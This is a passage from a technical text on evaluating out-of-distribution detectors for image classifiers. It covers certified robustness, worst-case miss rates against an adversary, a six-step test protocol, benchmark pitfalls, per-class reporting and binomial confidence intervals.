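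Certified detectors provide guarantees of this type. One technique, interval bound propagation, computes upper and lower limits for each value the network computes, over all permitted changes to an input. If the lowest anomaly score within these limits is still above the threshold, no permitted change can hide the input. Adversarial training, which includes altered inputs in the training data, can make a detector more resistant but provides no guarantee by itself.

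According to *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022), most studies of robust detectors test only small changes to existing images. A certificate of robustness to small changes does not cover larger ones, such as a rotation of the whole picture, or help with an out-of-distribution input that the detector accepts unaltered.

The optimality theorem assumes a fixed anomaly density f1 and gives the most powerful rule against it. It does not cover an adversary who studies the rule and then chooses f1. If nothing limits that choice, the adversary can put every input inside the accepted region, and the detector's power falls to zero.

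If an adversary's limited precision keeps the anomaly density at or below C, no region with the same false-alarm rate has a lower worst-case miss rate than the minimum-volume set. The bound given earlier limits the miss rate to C times the volume of the accepted region, and the adversary can reach this bound, up to 100%, by filling the region at density C.

This protection disappears at small values of C. In the worked example of a Gaussian in the unit square, the detector's miss rate against the adversary at α = 0.05 rises from 18.8% for C = 1 to 37.6% for C = 2, and reaches 100% at about C = 5.3. Someone who can craft individual inputs precisely faces no practical limit on C. A test for such a user should therefore report the miss rate after the worst permitted change to each input, since results on unaltered images don't measure it.

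### A test protocol

The following steps test for the kinds of miss described above:

1. Collect several kinds of out-of-distribution data, and don't use any of them to choose K, the distance, the network layer or the threshold. Include remote inputs, unseen classes similar to the nominal ones, and faults that produce blank or average inputs. If an adversary is a concern, include altered inputs too.
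2. Check that the out-of-distribution classes are absent from the reference set and from the classifier's training data.
3. Set the threshold on the calibration set for the false-alarm rate to be used. Report the miss rate at that threshold, along with the false-alarm rate measured on separate nominal test data.
4. Report miss rates for each kind of anomaly and false-alarm rates for each nominal class.
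5. Give a confidence interval for every rate.
6. If the purpose is to catch wrong answers, count the classifier's errors among the accepted inputs and its correct answers among the flagged ones.

The second step is easy to get wrong when a benchmark treats one of a collection's own classes as anomalous. Balachandran describes a test on scanned documents in which memos were the "unfamiliar" class, even though both the network's training data and the detectors' nominal data included them. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.634. It rose to 0.924 after Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, so a suspiciously low AUROC may result from a fault in the test.

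This check applies to the reference set and the classifier being tested. A general-purpose network such as DINOv2 may have been trained on similar images, which is harder to rule out. Results with such a network are most convincing when the test includes images that are unlikely to be in public collections.

Reporting results separately for each type of input matters because an average can hide a high error rate on one type. If one nominal class makes up 10% of inputs and the detector flags half of that class but no other nominal inputs, the overall false-alarm rate is still 5%. An average over anomalies can hide missed types in the same way. On a network trained on images of colon tissue, the nearest-neighbour score in *Domain Feature Collapse* missed 4.3% of Places scenes, but 26.7% of handwritten digits and 40.0% of images from unseen tissue classes.

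Small samples need intervals because a low miss rate can easily be luck. The table gives exact 95% binomial intervals for the true miss rate:

| Misses | Out-of-distribution inputs tested | Measured miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 5 | 50 | 10% | 3.3% to 21.8% |
| 50 | 500 | 10% | 7.5% to 13.0% |

These intervals assume independent inputs, so for video frames the user should resample whole recordings to compute them. They also apply only to the kinds of anomaly in the test. A test on five hundred photographs of textures gives a precise miss rate for textures, but little information about the miss rate for unfamiliar animals.
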